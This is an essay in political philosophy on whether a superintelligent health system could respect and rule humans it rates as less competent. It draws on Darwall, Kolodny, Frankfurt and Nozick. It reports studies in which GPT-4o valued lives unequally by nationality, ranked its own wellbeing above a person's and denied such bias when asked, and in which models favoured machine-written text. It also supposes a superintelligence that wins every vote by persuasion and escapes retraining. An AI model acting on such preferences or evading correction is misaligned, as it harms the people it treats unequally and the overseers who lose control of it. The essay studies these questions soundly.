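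Whether a low view of someone's judgment justifies overruling them depends on what competence is. It might be relative, so that a person is competent only by comparison with somebody else. Suppose a man with a mild intellectual disability makes medical choices that turn out well 40 per cent of the time, while Mara's turn out well 60 per cent of the time and the system's 95. If Mara's lead of 20 points entitles her to decide for him, the system's larger lead of 35 points entitles it to decide for her. Anyone could then be overruled except the most competent mind in existence, and it would lose that protection once somebody built a better one.

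Alternatively, competence might be a threshold, like Rawls's minimum for moral personality. Someone who pays her rent and keeps out of debt can manage her money, even if an accountant could manage it better. If we crudely set the threshold for medical choices at 50 per cent, the man falls below it and Mara passes. The system's 95 per cent gives it no authority over her. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) defends ordinary people along these lines, arguing that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberties of the incompetent for their own good, but doesn't let the cognitively enhanced do the same to everyone else.

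The threshold view fits our practice much better than the relative view. But Wikler noticed that how many people pass a threshold depends on how hard the tasks are, which society decides. If a bank offers one plain savings account instead of forty accounts with penalty clauses, more people can manage their money, although they are no cleverer.

Wikler returned to the point in a later essay on cognitive enhancement, extracts of which the economist Robin Hanson published in *Future Incompetence* (2009). Wikler writes that people with mild or even moderate intellectual disabilities who live on certain farms often don't seem slow to themselves, but do as soon as they move to the city. The majority arranges society to suit itself, and those who can't keep up become incompetent. They then need supervision, and others take away some of their rights to keep them safe. If part of the population greatly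 enhanced its intelligence, it could do the same to the rest of us. Wikler answers "In a word: yes" to the question of whether the enhanced would be entitled to take away our rights, presumably for humanitarian reasons.

A superintelligence could do this to Mara without moving the threshold. It could redesign the health service for minds like its own, so that each patient chose among four thousand treatment plans whose risks changed every hour. Her choices might turn out well only 30 per cent of the time. That would put her below the 50 per cent threshold, though nothing about her had changed, and the system could truthfully say that she needed a guardian.

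Hanson asked paternalists who think their superior minds justify ruling others' lives whether they would accept rule by people with greatly enhanced minds. Some might say yes, while others might conclude that we have been too quick to take decisions away from people with disabilities. Wikler wonders whether our suspicion of self-appointed guardians is justified, or whether we feel it only because this time we would be the ones under guardianship.

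One improvement is to judge competence separately for each kind of decision. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* questions the legal tradition that a person is either competent or not, and argues that limited guardianship laws can give people more freedom without removing protection they need. The system might check Mara's prescriptions for dangerous combinations, which she can't do, and leave the decision about the operation to her. *The Duty Against Paternalism* goes further, holding that freedom is worth protecting even in children, animals and adults who can't choose rationally. If that is right, the system would still have some reason to respect her refusal even if she failed every test of competence.

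Wikler's "yes" is most convincing once the difficult society exists, since it would be cruel to leave people in it without help. Whether anyone may build such a society is a separate question. He doubts that everyone has a natural right to self-determination strong enough to rule out every arrangement that puts less talented people at a disadvantage. His doubt is plausible for human societies, where simplifying everything would take a great deal away from the more able. For example, a city can't give up motorways just because some people will never be able to drive safely.

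A superintelligence would have less of an excuse, because the ability that makes its world too hard for humans also lets it easily give them a simpler way to navigate it. It could keep its four thousand plans and show Mara the best three on one page, with the risks in plain words and an option to refuse them all.

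## Whether an AI can give respect, and what present systems do

A health system that shows Mara three treatment plans on one page, with an option to refuse them all, treats her respectfully. It might do this because it gives proper weight to the fact that she is a person, or because its designers fixed the layout and it can't change it. An automatic door that stays open long enough for a man on crutches also accommodates him because of how it was designed, and nobody thinks the door respects him.

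### Showing respect and having it

Researchers who study the design of AI systems tend to think respectful behaviour is enough. In *Respectful Things* (2026; first version 2018), Van Kleek, Seymour and colleagues distinguish having respect for someone from behaving in ways that normally show it. They accept that a smart device may be capable only of the behaviour, but see "no functional difference" between how it behaves and how something that really has respect behaves.

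Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, also treat respect as behaviour. They argue that it matters morally how a person feels a system has treated her, even if the system can't intend offence. For instance, people have complained about self-checkout machines that publicly shamed them for scanning things wrongly, despite knowing that perhaps nobody had meant to be rude.

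Two systems can behave identically for years and still differ in how they would act in a new situation. Suppose one health system accepts refusals of surgery because a rule requires it to, and another accepts them because it treats patients as entitled to decide what happens to their bodies. When a patient named Mara refuses surgery, both accept her decision. Then a strong painkiller becomes available as a skin patch that nurses can apply while she sleeps. The first system has a nurse apply one overnight because its rule covers only surgery, while the second waits until morning to ask her.

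Because recognition respect is a disposition, it covers cases that haven't arisen yet. People would need at least this from a superintelligence, since it would often put them in situations that no rule-writer had foreseen. It is less clear that they could also demand a feeling. If the second system would ask Mara's permission whatever the treatment, listen to her reasons and admit its mistakes, she would have little to complain about if it felt nothing. (Lingle, who thinks respectful treatment derives from valuing a person's perspective, would say that something was still missing.)

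### What each kind of respect requires of a machine

The philosopher Mahrad Almotahari points out in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that recognition respect combines deliberating with acting on the result. Darwall's definition doesn't mention feelings. A machine could have this disposition if the fact that Mara is a person made the right difference to its decisions, and one could check this by changing the facts. The system should stop asking for consent if the hospital replaces Mara with a rubber dummy for training surgeons, but it should keep asking if she only makes more spelling mistakes in her messages.

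Some philosophers would deny that a machine deliberates at all. After all, we say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold without believing that it thinks as we do. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his colleagues, avoids this problem. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer because doing so is useful, as New Zealand did when it made the Whanganui River a legal person. It defines dignity as an especially weighty form of recognition respect for this conferred status. The paper is mostly about respect for AIs, but the definition also covers respect given by an AI. An AI would respect Mara by giving proper weight to the rights her community had conferred on her, whatever was going on inside it.

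This may make respect too easy to give. In a slave-owning society, a machine that honoured whatever status the community conferred would have treated an enslaved woman as property. Leibo and his colleagues accept that the bundle of rights that defines human personhood can also change, and they worry that AI might degrade it. If superintelligences came to decide which rights communities conferred, they could reduce human status to almost nothing and still give it full weight. Recognition respect for Mara as a person therefore has to respond to what she is, as well as to her current legal status.

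A machine could also have appraisal respect without feelings, but its favourable judgment has to depend on the person's merits. A chatbot that told every user "I admire your honesty" wouldn't be appraising anyone. If a system has appraisal respect for Ilse, the joiner who sold her van to keep her promise, it should rate her above a joiner who gave up nothing to keep his. It should also lower its rating if it learns that her brother had already offered to buy her a new van.

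Praise that ignores merit can be disrespectful. Alberts and colleagues' examples of covertly offensive behaviour include a message that reads "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" and flattery that sounds patronising. A superintelligence that thought all human work was poor might praise everything to be kind. It would usually show an adult more respect by telling her what was wrong with her work.

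### Respect in conversation

Almotahari adapts Darwall's idea to conversation. You have what he calls discursive respect for someone if you are disposed to give proper weight to what she wants from the conversation, and to act accordingly. If she asks which platform her train leaves from, you try to tell her something relevant, informative and true.

Almotahari argues that present language models are incapable of discursive respect. When two people are trying to find something out together and one has discursive respect for the other, the second takes advantage of the first unless he returns it. So if a chatbot had discursive respect for you, you would owe it the same. But you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the tab while it is still answering, whereas you would owe a person an apology if you walked off while she was speaking. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot never had discursive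 respect for you.

This argument depends on a close link between giving respect and being entitled to it. Almotahari suggests that we may owe discursive respect only to beings that would suffer without it, for example by feeling small. A superintelligence might be immune to that harm. If so, nobody would wrong it by closing the tab, but it could still take great care to tell Mara what she wanted to know.

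He also argues, more directly, that a language model may be indifferent to the truth of what it tells you, because training rewards it for plausible continuations of a text whether or not they are accurate. This is a good reason to doubt that a model trained only in this way has discursive respect. It is weaker when developers have also trained the model to be accurate, and it would not apply to a superintelligence that checked its answers because Mara needed them to be right.

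Almotahari's view of children is more worrying for humans. He thinks conversations with very young children aren't cooperative in his sense, because the cognitive difference makes the adult a caretaker who does most of the conversational work. When small children are uncooperative, we manage them instead of blaming them. A superintelligence might put all its conversations with humans in this category. But a toddler is a poor conversation partner because she can't yet keep track of what the other person wants to know, and Mara can. If the system asks her where it hurts, she can give a true and useful answer, and it could fairly blame her if she lied.

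Alberts and colleagues turn respect into three duties: to affirm a person's sense of autonomy, competence and self-worth. They take these largely from psychological research on what people need to do well. The duties are useful to designers because psychologists already have ways of measuring whether these needs are met. But a system could score well on such measures without respecting anyone. Mara may have felt fully autonomous and competent when the system left physiotherapy off her list of treatments. As a system becomes more persuasive, people's reports of how they feel become weaker evidence of whether it respects them.

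### Forced choices between lives

Some experiments bear on whether language models give people equal weight, although the researchers weren't testing Darwall's distinction. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to say which state of the world it preferred, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair in both orders so that a habit of choosing the first option wouldn't look like a preference.

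Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome a utility, a number that varies randomly around an average, fitted to predict the model's choices as well as possible. If one outcome's average is one unit higher than another's and their variances add up to one, the model should choose the higher one about 84 per cent of the time. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers infer that these models have coherent values.

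To compare lives, they varied the number of people and their country and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of lives and ln is the natural logarithm. As an invented example, suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, ten American lives have the same utility, so the exchange rate is ten to one.

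By this method, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of some humans. Mazeika and colleagues say that the same model may deny favouring any country if asked outright.

A model that really traded lives in this way would not be giving people equal recognition. But this wouldn't show that low appraisal was the cause, because being Japanese isn't a merit and the exchange rates don't depend on any rating of Americans' honesty or judgment. A more direct test would use the two patient files that differ only in the estimate of how well the patient reasons.

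The exchange rates are also far removed from the model's actual answers. On a logarithmic curve where a is 1, the second life saved adds about 0.69 to the utility, while the 101st adds only about 0.01. Someone who respected the 101st person as much as the first would not choose like this. The answers may partly reflect how good the news sounds, and "101 people saved" sounds much like "100 people saved". If so, small differences in how good the news sounds can become large ratios of lives.

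### What happens when the question changes

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o compared lives from different countries on two scales. The four-point scale forced it to favour one side, and its answers produced a ranking of countries. The five-point scale included a neutral midpoint, meaning that the lives were equally valuable, and GPT-4o consistently chose it.

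This weakens the case that GPT-4o values some nationalities more, but doesn't remove it. A system that valued two patients equally and had only one bed could choose at random, so its forced choices should split evenly over many trials. The ranking suggests that something in the model biases its choices when it can't answer "equal". That would matter in a hospital, where the system often has to choose.

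One critic reran the comparison of lives with a reworded prompt and found much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. One of the original researchers agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and reported that the exchange rates were much closer to one to one when models reasoned before answering. That is mildly encouraging, because a system that allocated hospital beds would presumably reason first.

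Models' answers to other moral questions also depend on how the prompt is worded. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier study of trolley problems, in which someone can save several people by letting or making another die. It gave each of four OpenAI models the original prompt 1,000 times per dilemma, then tried different wordings, and found effects of 69 to 100 percentage points. If, as the paper says, "No prompt variant is neutral", the critic's prompt doesn't reveal what GPT-4o truly values any more than the original one does.

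The pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium (2025) later repeated the lives experiment in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, using models available in October 2025 and comparing people by race, sex and immigration status. According to the post, Grok 4 Fast was the only model that treated races and sexes roughly equally. This suggests that the unequal rates were not limited to GPT-4o, but the post used much the same method, so the doubts about wording apply to it too.

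*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's preferences between countries shift with its deployment context. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) measured models' utilities again, using a median of about 9,100 forced choices for each model and topic, and described a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. With such a gap, a bias that appears only in questionnaires might never harm Mara, but a model that answers them fairly might still treat her unfairly.

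### A preference for text written by models

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested how language models choose between items described by people and items described by models. They collected 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a human-written description, and had five language models write descriptions of the same items. The models then chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy, without being told who had written each description.

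The models chose GPT-4's version over the human-written one for 89 per cent of products, 78 per cent of papers and 70 per cent of films. Human judges chose it for 36, 61 and 58 per cent. When GPT-3.5 had written the text, the difference between models and humans was smaller, and for films it disappeared. Laurito and colleagues compare models with humans because the model-written descriptions might be better. But they had only 13 human judges, six for each set of items, so the comparison is weak, and they call the findings preliminary.

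Some models also tended to choose whichever description came first, which could hide a preference for model-written text. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first option 80 per cent of the time regardless of content, and picks the model-written text in 90 per cent of the remaining cases. If each text comes first equally often, the model-written text wins 40 per cent of all choices through position and 18 per cent through content. The total of 58 per cent suggests only a slight preference, although the model's actual preference is strong.

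The models mostly share a preference for a certain kind of prose. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same data to test whether each model also recognises and favours its own writing. After he adjusted for how attractive each model's text was to all the others, and for each model's general preference for machine-written text, models favoured their own text by only 1.9 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the true figure could be zero. The data would very probably have revealed a preference of five points, but not one of two or three.

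On this evidence, the models were rating texts, not showing contempt for human writers, though people lost out as a result. But a rating of someone's prose could easily affect how much weight a system gives her claims. Suppose two women complain that the nearest maternity ward is now two hours away. One writes her complaint herself, and the other has a chatbot write it. If the system finds the chatbot's version more convincing, it gives one woman's claim more weight for a reason unrelated to what it owes either of them. Laurito and colleagues didn't test complaints, but they warn of a "gate tax", where people have to pay for a good model to avoid being passed over by other models.

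These experiments reveal very little about a superintelligence. Laurito and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024, which chose between short texts with nothing at stake. More importantly, none of the models in these studies was far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task, so the studies couldn't show whether a mind that correctly rated human judgment far below its own would keep that rating from affecting how it treated people.

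Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences and that these preferences differed less from model to model. One can't safely extend these trends to a superintelligence, because a preference for treating everyone equally would be just as coherent as a preference for Japanese lives. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in situations that the training hadn't covered. This suggests that developers can change a present model's preferences, though perhaps not those of a system that can tell what they are trying to do.

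### What developers tell their models to do

Companies that build these models now publish rules about how the models should treat users. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour her autonomy. The constitution also warns against lecturing people who haven't asked for it, a common form of condescension.

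The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to raise a concern briefly and respectfully if a user's request seems to conflict with her longer-term goals. Once she understands the concern, the model should respect her decision.

Both companies would have the health system advise Mara to have the operation and then accept her refusal, but their rules could lead to different decisions in harder cases. Under Anthropic's rule, the system would weigh autonomy against welfare, as Bob's doctor did, so a large enough benefit to Mara could outweigh her refusal. OpenAI's rule comes closer to treating her decision as final, but only once she has understood the concern. A superintelligence could always say that she hadn't, because it would always understand something about the operation that she didn't. The rule protects her only if understanding means knowing roughly what the operation involves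 and what could go wrong, as it does when a surgeon asks for her consent.

Rules like these also describe how a company wants its models to behave, and the models don't always comply. A user who finds a chatbot condescending can complain to the company or switch to another chatbot, and the company can retrain the model. Mara can't switch to another health service, and the city could retrain a superintelligence only if the city still had the power to.

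## Whether social status and self-respect survive

Suppose the city's health system gives Mara and everyone else full recognition respect but accurately rates human judgment far below its own. Humans might still have become a lower class. A butler has lower status than his employers even if they never insult him, lie to him or read his letters.

### Equality as a way of relating

Relational equality is the view that equality is mainly about relations like the butler's, and less about how much each person has. *Unequally Egalitarian* describes it as the view that in a just society people relate to each other as equals, free from domination and oppression. Some philosophers call this social equality, and *Social Equality* (2015), whose editors include Carina Fourie, treats the two names as equivalent. Much of the recent debate began with a 1999 essay by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. emptywheel's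 *Freedom and Equality* (2019) summarises a later chapter in which she distinguishes hierarchies of command, standing and esteem. A superintelligence that ran the city would command people and outshine them, even if it gave its own interests no extra weight.

Treating everyone alike wouldn't change that. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that governments must show their subjects equal concern and respect. According to *Private (Law) Egalitarianism*, Samuel Scheffler called this kind of equality "the virtue of sovereigns". A superintelligence could have this virtue perfectly, and Mara and the mayor would still be equals only as two subjects of a fair king are.

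In *The Pecking Order*, Niko Kolodny (2023) argues that social hierarchies consist of inequalities of power, authority or regard. An employer who can dismiss his cook has power over her. A foreman has authority if the workers are expected to do as he says. Regard is favourable treatment, such as courtesy and a willingness to serve someone's interests. A family has more regard than others if shopkeepers always serve them first.

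Kolodny argues that people have a claim against being placed below others in these ways, which he calls a claim against inferiority. It is separate from their claims to be helped and not to be injured. Even if a state violated nobody's rights and provided for everyone, its subjects could still object that some people ruled over the rest.

### Whether a machine can be anyone's superior

Kolodny's claim applies only to relations between human beings, not to relations with artificial or collective entities, as Icardi (2025) explains in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*. Kolodny's view of the state suggests why. He says that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people" (quoted in Sharp 2023, *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*), whereas there might be nobody behind a superintelligence.

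If Kolodny is right, Mara may be the inferior of whoever controls the health system, but not of the system itself. Six engineers who could set its aims, for example, would have enormous power over the whole city. If nobody controls the system, she depends on it much as a farmer depends on the rain.

That seems right for a system without desires or feelings, but it is less convincing for a superintelligence with purposes and moral standing of its own. A company's power over its staff belongs to the people who run it, so it makes sense to focus on them rather than on the company. A superintelligence's power might belong to it alone, in which case a person who had to obey it would have a master in every sense that usually matters.

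The system could also make some people inferior to others. In a 2025 reply to critics, *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny distinguishes having power over someone from having more power than that person has over others. He imagines a society where drivers pick up white hitchhikers but not black ones. White hitchhikers have no power over black hitchhikers, but they can get drivers to help them and black hitchhikers can't. Similarly, if the health system acted on complaints from good reasoners and ignored the rest, Mara's surgeon would have more influence over the hospital than Mara did, without being able to tell her what to do.

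### What a low rating does by itself

A low opinion of Mara doesn't give the system power or authority over her, just as a stranger on a train can't make you change seats merely by being much cleverer than you. To have power, the system needs control of something she depends on, such as the appointment book, and to have authority it needs a rule or custom that people follow its instructions.

Regard is more closely connected with esteem, but it too requires more than a private opinion. Wolff, in *Equality and Hierarchy*, describes hierarchies of esteem as having no consequences beyond praise or admiration. Van Wietmarschen (2021), in *What is social hierarchy?*, argues that a social hierarchy exists only where social norms require people to value those in some positions more than people in others. Professional tennis players, for example, form a hierarchy of prestige because they expect one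 another to admire and imitate the best players. If unequal esteem were enough, a listener who preferred one musician to another would create a tiny hierarchy between the two musicians.

On this account, the system's private rating of Mara does not affect her social position. Her position would change if nurses had to stop talking whenever the system spoke, or if everyone expected patients to apologise for disagreeing with it.

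Some relational egalitarians think people must also regard each other as equals. *What Relational Egalitarians Should (Not) Believe* examines this view using an imaginary racist, Connor, who thinks Black people are morally inferior but doesn't treat them that way. Even if this belief stops Connor from relating to them as equals, the system's low rating of Mara needn't have the same effect, because it concerns her reasoning, not her worth.

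Kolodny objects to inequalities of regard only when they are unmerited. Suppose the law punishes assaults on white people more severely than assaults on black people, even though both punishments deter equally well. Black people are no less safe, but the law still treats them as inferior. By contrast, if people admire the superintelligence for its excellent forecasts, their admiration is merited.

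It is less clear what else the superintelligence has earned. *Seeing one another as equals* criticises the most influential account of status hierarchies for relying on an unspecified idea of merit. Excellent forecasts might merit only praise, or they might also merit the first word at every meeting. *Work, Social Status & Self-Esteem* (Sogani 2025) reports a relevant example from the philosopher Daniel Viehoff. Other drivers give way to a doctor on duty because anyone might need a doctor, but they give way to a lord's carriage because they think a lord's interests count for more. If a superintelligent health system breaks down, its repair crew should get through traffic for the same reason as the doctor. But if clerks answer its messages before patients' messages just because it is the superior mind, they are treating its interests as more important, as the drivers do with the lord's.

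Esteem can lead to power and authority without anyone planning it. *Social hierarchy* (Magee and Galinsky, 2008) describes how status creates expectations and opportunities that favour people who already have it. Suppose a hospital committee finds that the system always correctly predicts how many beds the hospital will need. The committee starts asking it about staffing, and later about which wards to close. Each decision to ask is sensible, but after ten years the nurses have stopped offering their views and nobody remembers how to plan a ward without the system.

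Thomas (2005), in *Moral Equality and Natural Inferiority*, doubts that people can easily give full recognition respect to someone they rate very low. He uses the example of Kant, whose moral theory requires respect for every person, but who held racist views about the intelligence of Black people. Kant once dismissed a Black carpenter who had reproached white men, calling the man's colour "a clear proof that what he said was stupid". Kant's view of Black people's intelligence was false, but Thomas thinks the problem would remain even if a group really were vastly less intelligent. Others might find it so hard to respect that group that we would blame them less for failing.

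Thomas writes about human psychology, and a machine might not have the visceral feelings that he thinks can override people's principles. But the hospital's human staff would have them. After years of working beside the superintelligence, a manager might dismiss a patient's complaint as Kant dismissed the carpenter's, because he no longer expects patients to say anything worth hearing.

### When unequal power is acceptable

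A flight attendant can order passengers to sit down, but this doesn't make them her inferiors. This is one of Icardi's examples of what Kolodny calls tempering factors, conditions that make an inequality less objectionable or not objectionable at all. The attendant's authority lasts for only one flight. A teacher's authority covers only certain matters, so he can set homework but can't tell his pupils whom to marry.

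A ruling superintelligence could accept similar limits, but they might not restrict it much. Even if the health system had authority only over health, it could find a medical reason to interfere in almost anything, because people's health depends on what they eat, where they live and how they work.

Kolodny also requires that an office exist for impersonal reasons and that its holder have no more discretion than those reasons justify. In some ways a machine could meet this condition better than a human official, since it has no relatives to favor and might have no use for a bribe. But people would put a superintelligence in charge for its judgment, which a rule book couldn't replace, so they would probably have to give it more discretion than they have ever given a hospital manager.

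Another factor is how easily people can escape. Sharp argues that this depends partly on how we design institutions, and that freer movement across borders would make particular rulers easier to escape. Mara has no other health service, but the city could keep a human-run clinic for people who wanted one. Moving to another city wouldn't help her if the same system ran the hospitals there.

An inequality may also be less objectionable when the people are equals in some other relationship. A surgeon gives a nurse orders during an operation, but they each have one vote and sing in the same choir. It is hard to think of a relationship in which Mara and a superintelligence would be equals. The superintelligence would sing better than anyone else in the choir, and giving it one vote would be awkward if it could copy itself.

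Kolodny's defence of democracy depends most on equal influence over those in power. According to Wilson (2024), in a review of *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny thinks the people must be able to choose who holds office, overrule officials' decisions and give them directions that they follow. The officials are then subordinate to the people as a whole. Since every citizen has an equal opportunity to influence what the people decide, no citizen is subordinate to anyone.

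The city could treat the health system as such an official. Residents could vote every few years on whether to keep it, and an elected council could set its aims and reverse its decisions. A single vote to install it would not be enough. Sharp considers the objection that bondsmen who choose their next master together are still in bondage, and replies that Kolodny requires regular elections and several of the other tempering factors.

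A superintelligence might keep all these arrangements and still get its way by persuading people. Kolodny says representatives may try to change voters' minds by rational argument, but not by manipulation, and may not go ahead if they clearly fail to persuade them. Suppose the city votes to keep a maternity ward open, and the system is right that closing it would save lives. Kolodny accepts that overriding the people might be correct, but says it would not be democratic. A system that wins every vote is a harder case, because the residents all have equal influence and yet every decision goes its way. Nobody finds out whether it would accept a refusal, as with a patient whom it always persuades.

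Wilson notes that one could reply to Kolodny that something short of democracy, such as equal consideration for all citizens, might be enough. A superintelligence could give equal consideration more reliably than any government has, but people would again be equal only as subjects.

A superintelligence could avoid the problem by not ruling. Icardi discusses the case of a gentle giant who could do whatever he liked to a community but has no wish to, and who exiles himself to a nearby hill. Republicans such as Pettit generally think he still dominates the community, because he could come back. According to Icardi, Kolodny thinks its members are not his inferiors, because he isn't exercising his power. If Kolodny is right, a superintelligence that kept to itself could leave human social status intact, though people would still have reason to watch it.

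### Frankfurt's objection to equality

Harry Frankfurt would question whether being a social inferior is bad in itself. In *Equality and Respect* (1997), he argues that equality of any kind has no moral value of its own. He thinks it matters whether people have good lives, and someone can have a good life while doing worse than others. On this view, if Mara has good friends, interesting work and no pain, the existence of a machine with a far better life doesn't make hers worse.

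Frankfurt thinks people often confuse equality with respect, which does matter. In his sense, you respect someone if you deal with him only on the basis of facts about him that are relevant to the issue. His example comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that dividing a cake equally among ten people needs no justification. Frankfurt replies that the equal division is justified because Berlin has the same information about each of them, namely none, so it would be arbitrary to give anyone a bigger slice.

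A superintelligence would seldom be so ignorant. It might know that one guest is diabetic and another hasn't eaten since yesterday, and respect in Frankfurt's sense would then favour unequal slices. This could conflict with Carter's view that we should disregard differences in people's basic capacities even when we know about them. Frankfurt allows that if people are entitled to something simply because they are human, their other differences are irrelevant and respect requires equality. But he doesn't say whether that includes a vote or the final say over one's medical treatment.

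He also explains that disrespect hurts because when others ignore an important fact about a person, they treat part of his life as unreal, which can threaten his own sense that he is real. The patient who wrote about the maternity ward would suffer this if the system left her comment unread.

Frankfurt can account for some of Kolodny's cases. A law that punishes assaults differently according to the victim's race relies on an irrelevant fact, so it is disrespectful in his sense. But suppose a superintelligence makes all the decisions in a city and nobody has a vote. It considers every relevant fact about each person, and everyone has a good life. Unless people are entitled to a say, Frankfurt seems to have no objection. Kolodny does, because all the residents live under a master, if a machine can be one.

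Sharp points out that Kolodny doesn't say which interest lies behind claims against inferiority, whereas claims to help rest on the obvious interest in having a good life. That gives a sceptic some reason to side with Frankfurt. Still, Frankfurt is much more convincing about esteem than about power. You lose nothing when you learn that a neighbour is far wiser than you are, but you do lose something if she then starts to run your life, even if she runs it well.

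### Kinds of self-respect

How others treat us can also strengthen or damage our self-respect. Kant thought we have a duty to respect ourselves as the moral equals of others. Stark (2020) explains in *Self-respect* that Rawls thought a just society must provide the "social bases of self-respect", because people's lives are severely diminished without self-respect.

Philosophers have used Darwall's distinction to divide self-respect in two. According to Sogani, recognition self-respect is a secure belief in one's dignity, which people need to demand their rights with confidence. Appraisal self-respect is confidence that one has valuable talents and aims. Crego (2023), in *Three kinds of self-respect in Rawls*, thinks this division misses something in Rawls and adds a third kind, "value-confidence", which is confidence in the worth of the particular kind of life one has chosen.

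Suppose Mara's surgeon, Anton, has all three. He would complain if the hospital stopped paying him, because he knows he has the same rights as anyone else. He believes he operates well and is honest with his patients. He also thinks helping people walk is a good way to spend a life. Then the health system starts operating with robotic arms, and its patients have a third as many complications as his.

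Anton has no reason to lose his recognition self-respect, since his rights never depended on how well he operated. He might lose it anyway if the hospital treated him as an obstacle, or if he came to think that someone so easily outperformed had no right to complain.

Anton has a reason to think less of his surgical skill, but not of his character. Dillon's *What's a Woman Worth?* examines the role of evaluative self-respect, which concerns the kind of person you are, in the life of someone who sincerely wants to be good. Anton might be proud that he once told a patient about a mistake she would never have noticed. The system's lower complication rate gives him no reason to be less proud of that. Dillon accepts that oppression can distort how people evaluate themselves, but argues that evaluative self-respect can have moral value even when it goes wrong, and can help oppressed people free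 themselves.

How much Anton loses also depends on whose standards count. On what Stark calls the subjective view, people have self-respect as long as they value themselves by their own standards. If Anton's standard was to be the best surgeon in the city, he no longer meets it because of the machine, but he still meets his standard if it was never to operate on anyone who didn't need it. On the objective view, some attitudes and actions show self-respect whatever the person's standards are. A patient who let the system make all her decisions because she thought her own wishes didn't matter might lack self-respect on this view, even if she was content with herself.

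Anton's value-confidence depends on what he valued. If he cared only that people could walk, he should be delighted, because more of them now can. If he cared about being the one who helped them, he has lost that chance to the machine. He may still believe that surgery was a worthwhile life but have no idea what would be one now.

### The basketball player in the village

The American philosopher Robert Nozick thought that people judge how well they do something by comparing themselves with others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a man in an isolated mountain village who can make 15 jump shots in 150 tries, while everyone else there can make only one. The man and his neighbours think he is very good at basketball until Jerry West, one of the best professional players of the time, arrives.

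Nozick argued that we can judge a score of 15 out of 150 good or bad only by comparing it with what other people can do. If everyone were as gifted as Aristotle or Goethe, they would think themselves ordinary. He therefore doubted that society could secure everyone's self-esteem by making people more equal in one respect, since they would start comparing themselves in another. He thought it more promising for a society to have many different pursuits and no agreement on which matter most, so that more people could find something they did well.

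A superintelligence could undermine that solution. Someone who is bad at basketball can take up chess, and someone who is bad at chess can write songs, but a superintelligence would be better than either of them at nearly everything that depends on thinking. If people compared themselves with it, changing pursuits wouldn't help them much.

People don't compare themselves with everything that outperforms them, though. Sprinters aren't ashamed that motorcycles are faster. The villager may mind being worse than Jerry West because West is a man playing the same game, with arms and legs like his own. As with esteem from others, much depends on whom people compare themselves with. A superintelligence might seem more like a motorcycle than like West, especially to people who grew up with it, but it might seem more like West if it talked with them, understood their jokes and worked alongside them.

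Frankfurt's answer differs from Nozick's. He thinks comparisons with others can help a person understand her situation, but whether her life is going well depends on whether it suits her capacities and needs and gives her what she cares about. Comparison does seem to determine whether the villager is good at basketball, as Nozick says, but not whether his afternoons on the court are worth having. Being outplayed by Jerry West takes much less from someone who plays because he loves the game than from someone who plays to be the best.

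### Players whom machines have surpassed

Professional Go players have already had an experience like the villager's. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Lee evidently compared himself with the program, since he explained his 2019 retirement by saying that even if he became the best human player, there was an entity he could not defeat.

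Other professionals kept playing, and their play improved. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a strong Go program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also tried new moves more often, and these tended to be better than the new moves players had tried before.

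This suggests that being outclassed needn't make people give up or stop thinking for themselves. But the study measured moves, not self-respect, and it would have missed any player too discouraged to compete. Human Go champions also still have an audience, because spectators want to see which person wins. Most of Anton's patients just want to walk, and they will choose the machine if it is safer.

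### Acceptance without admiration

Psychologists also distinguish respect people get simply as members of a group from respect they earn. Ronnie Janoff-Bulman and Amelie Werther (2008) call these categorical and contingent respect. Yuen Huo and Kevin Binning (2008) propose that people's well-being depends more on feeling accepted by a group, while their willingness to contribute depends more on feeling highly rated within it.

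If that is right, a superintelligence that accepted everyone and admired nobody might leave people fairly content but with little desire to do anything for the city. But the theory concerns groups of humans, and people may not care whether a machine admires them as long as their friends do.

Sogani assumes that most of us need some esteem from others to be secure in our appraisal self-respect, and points out that some jobs bring far more of it than others. A scientist with a groundbreaking theory can win enormous praise, while a call centre agent may never receive anything similar, however well she does her job. If a superintelligence produced the theories, the scientist would be in much the same position as the agent. People could still admire one another, but they would have fewer occasions to do so at work.

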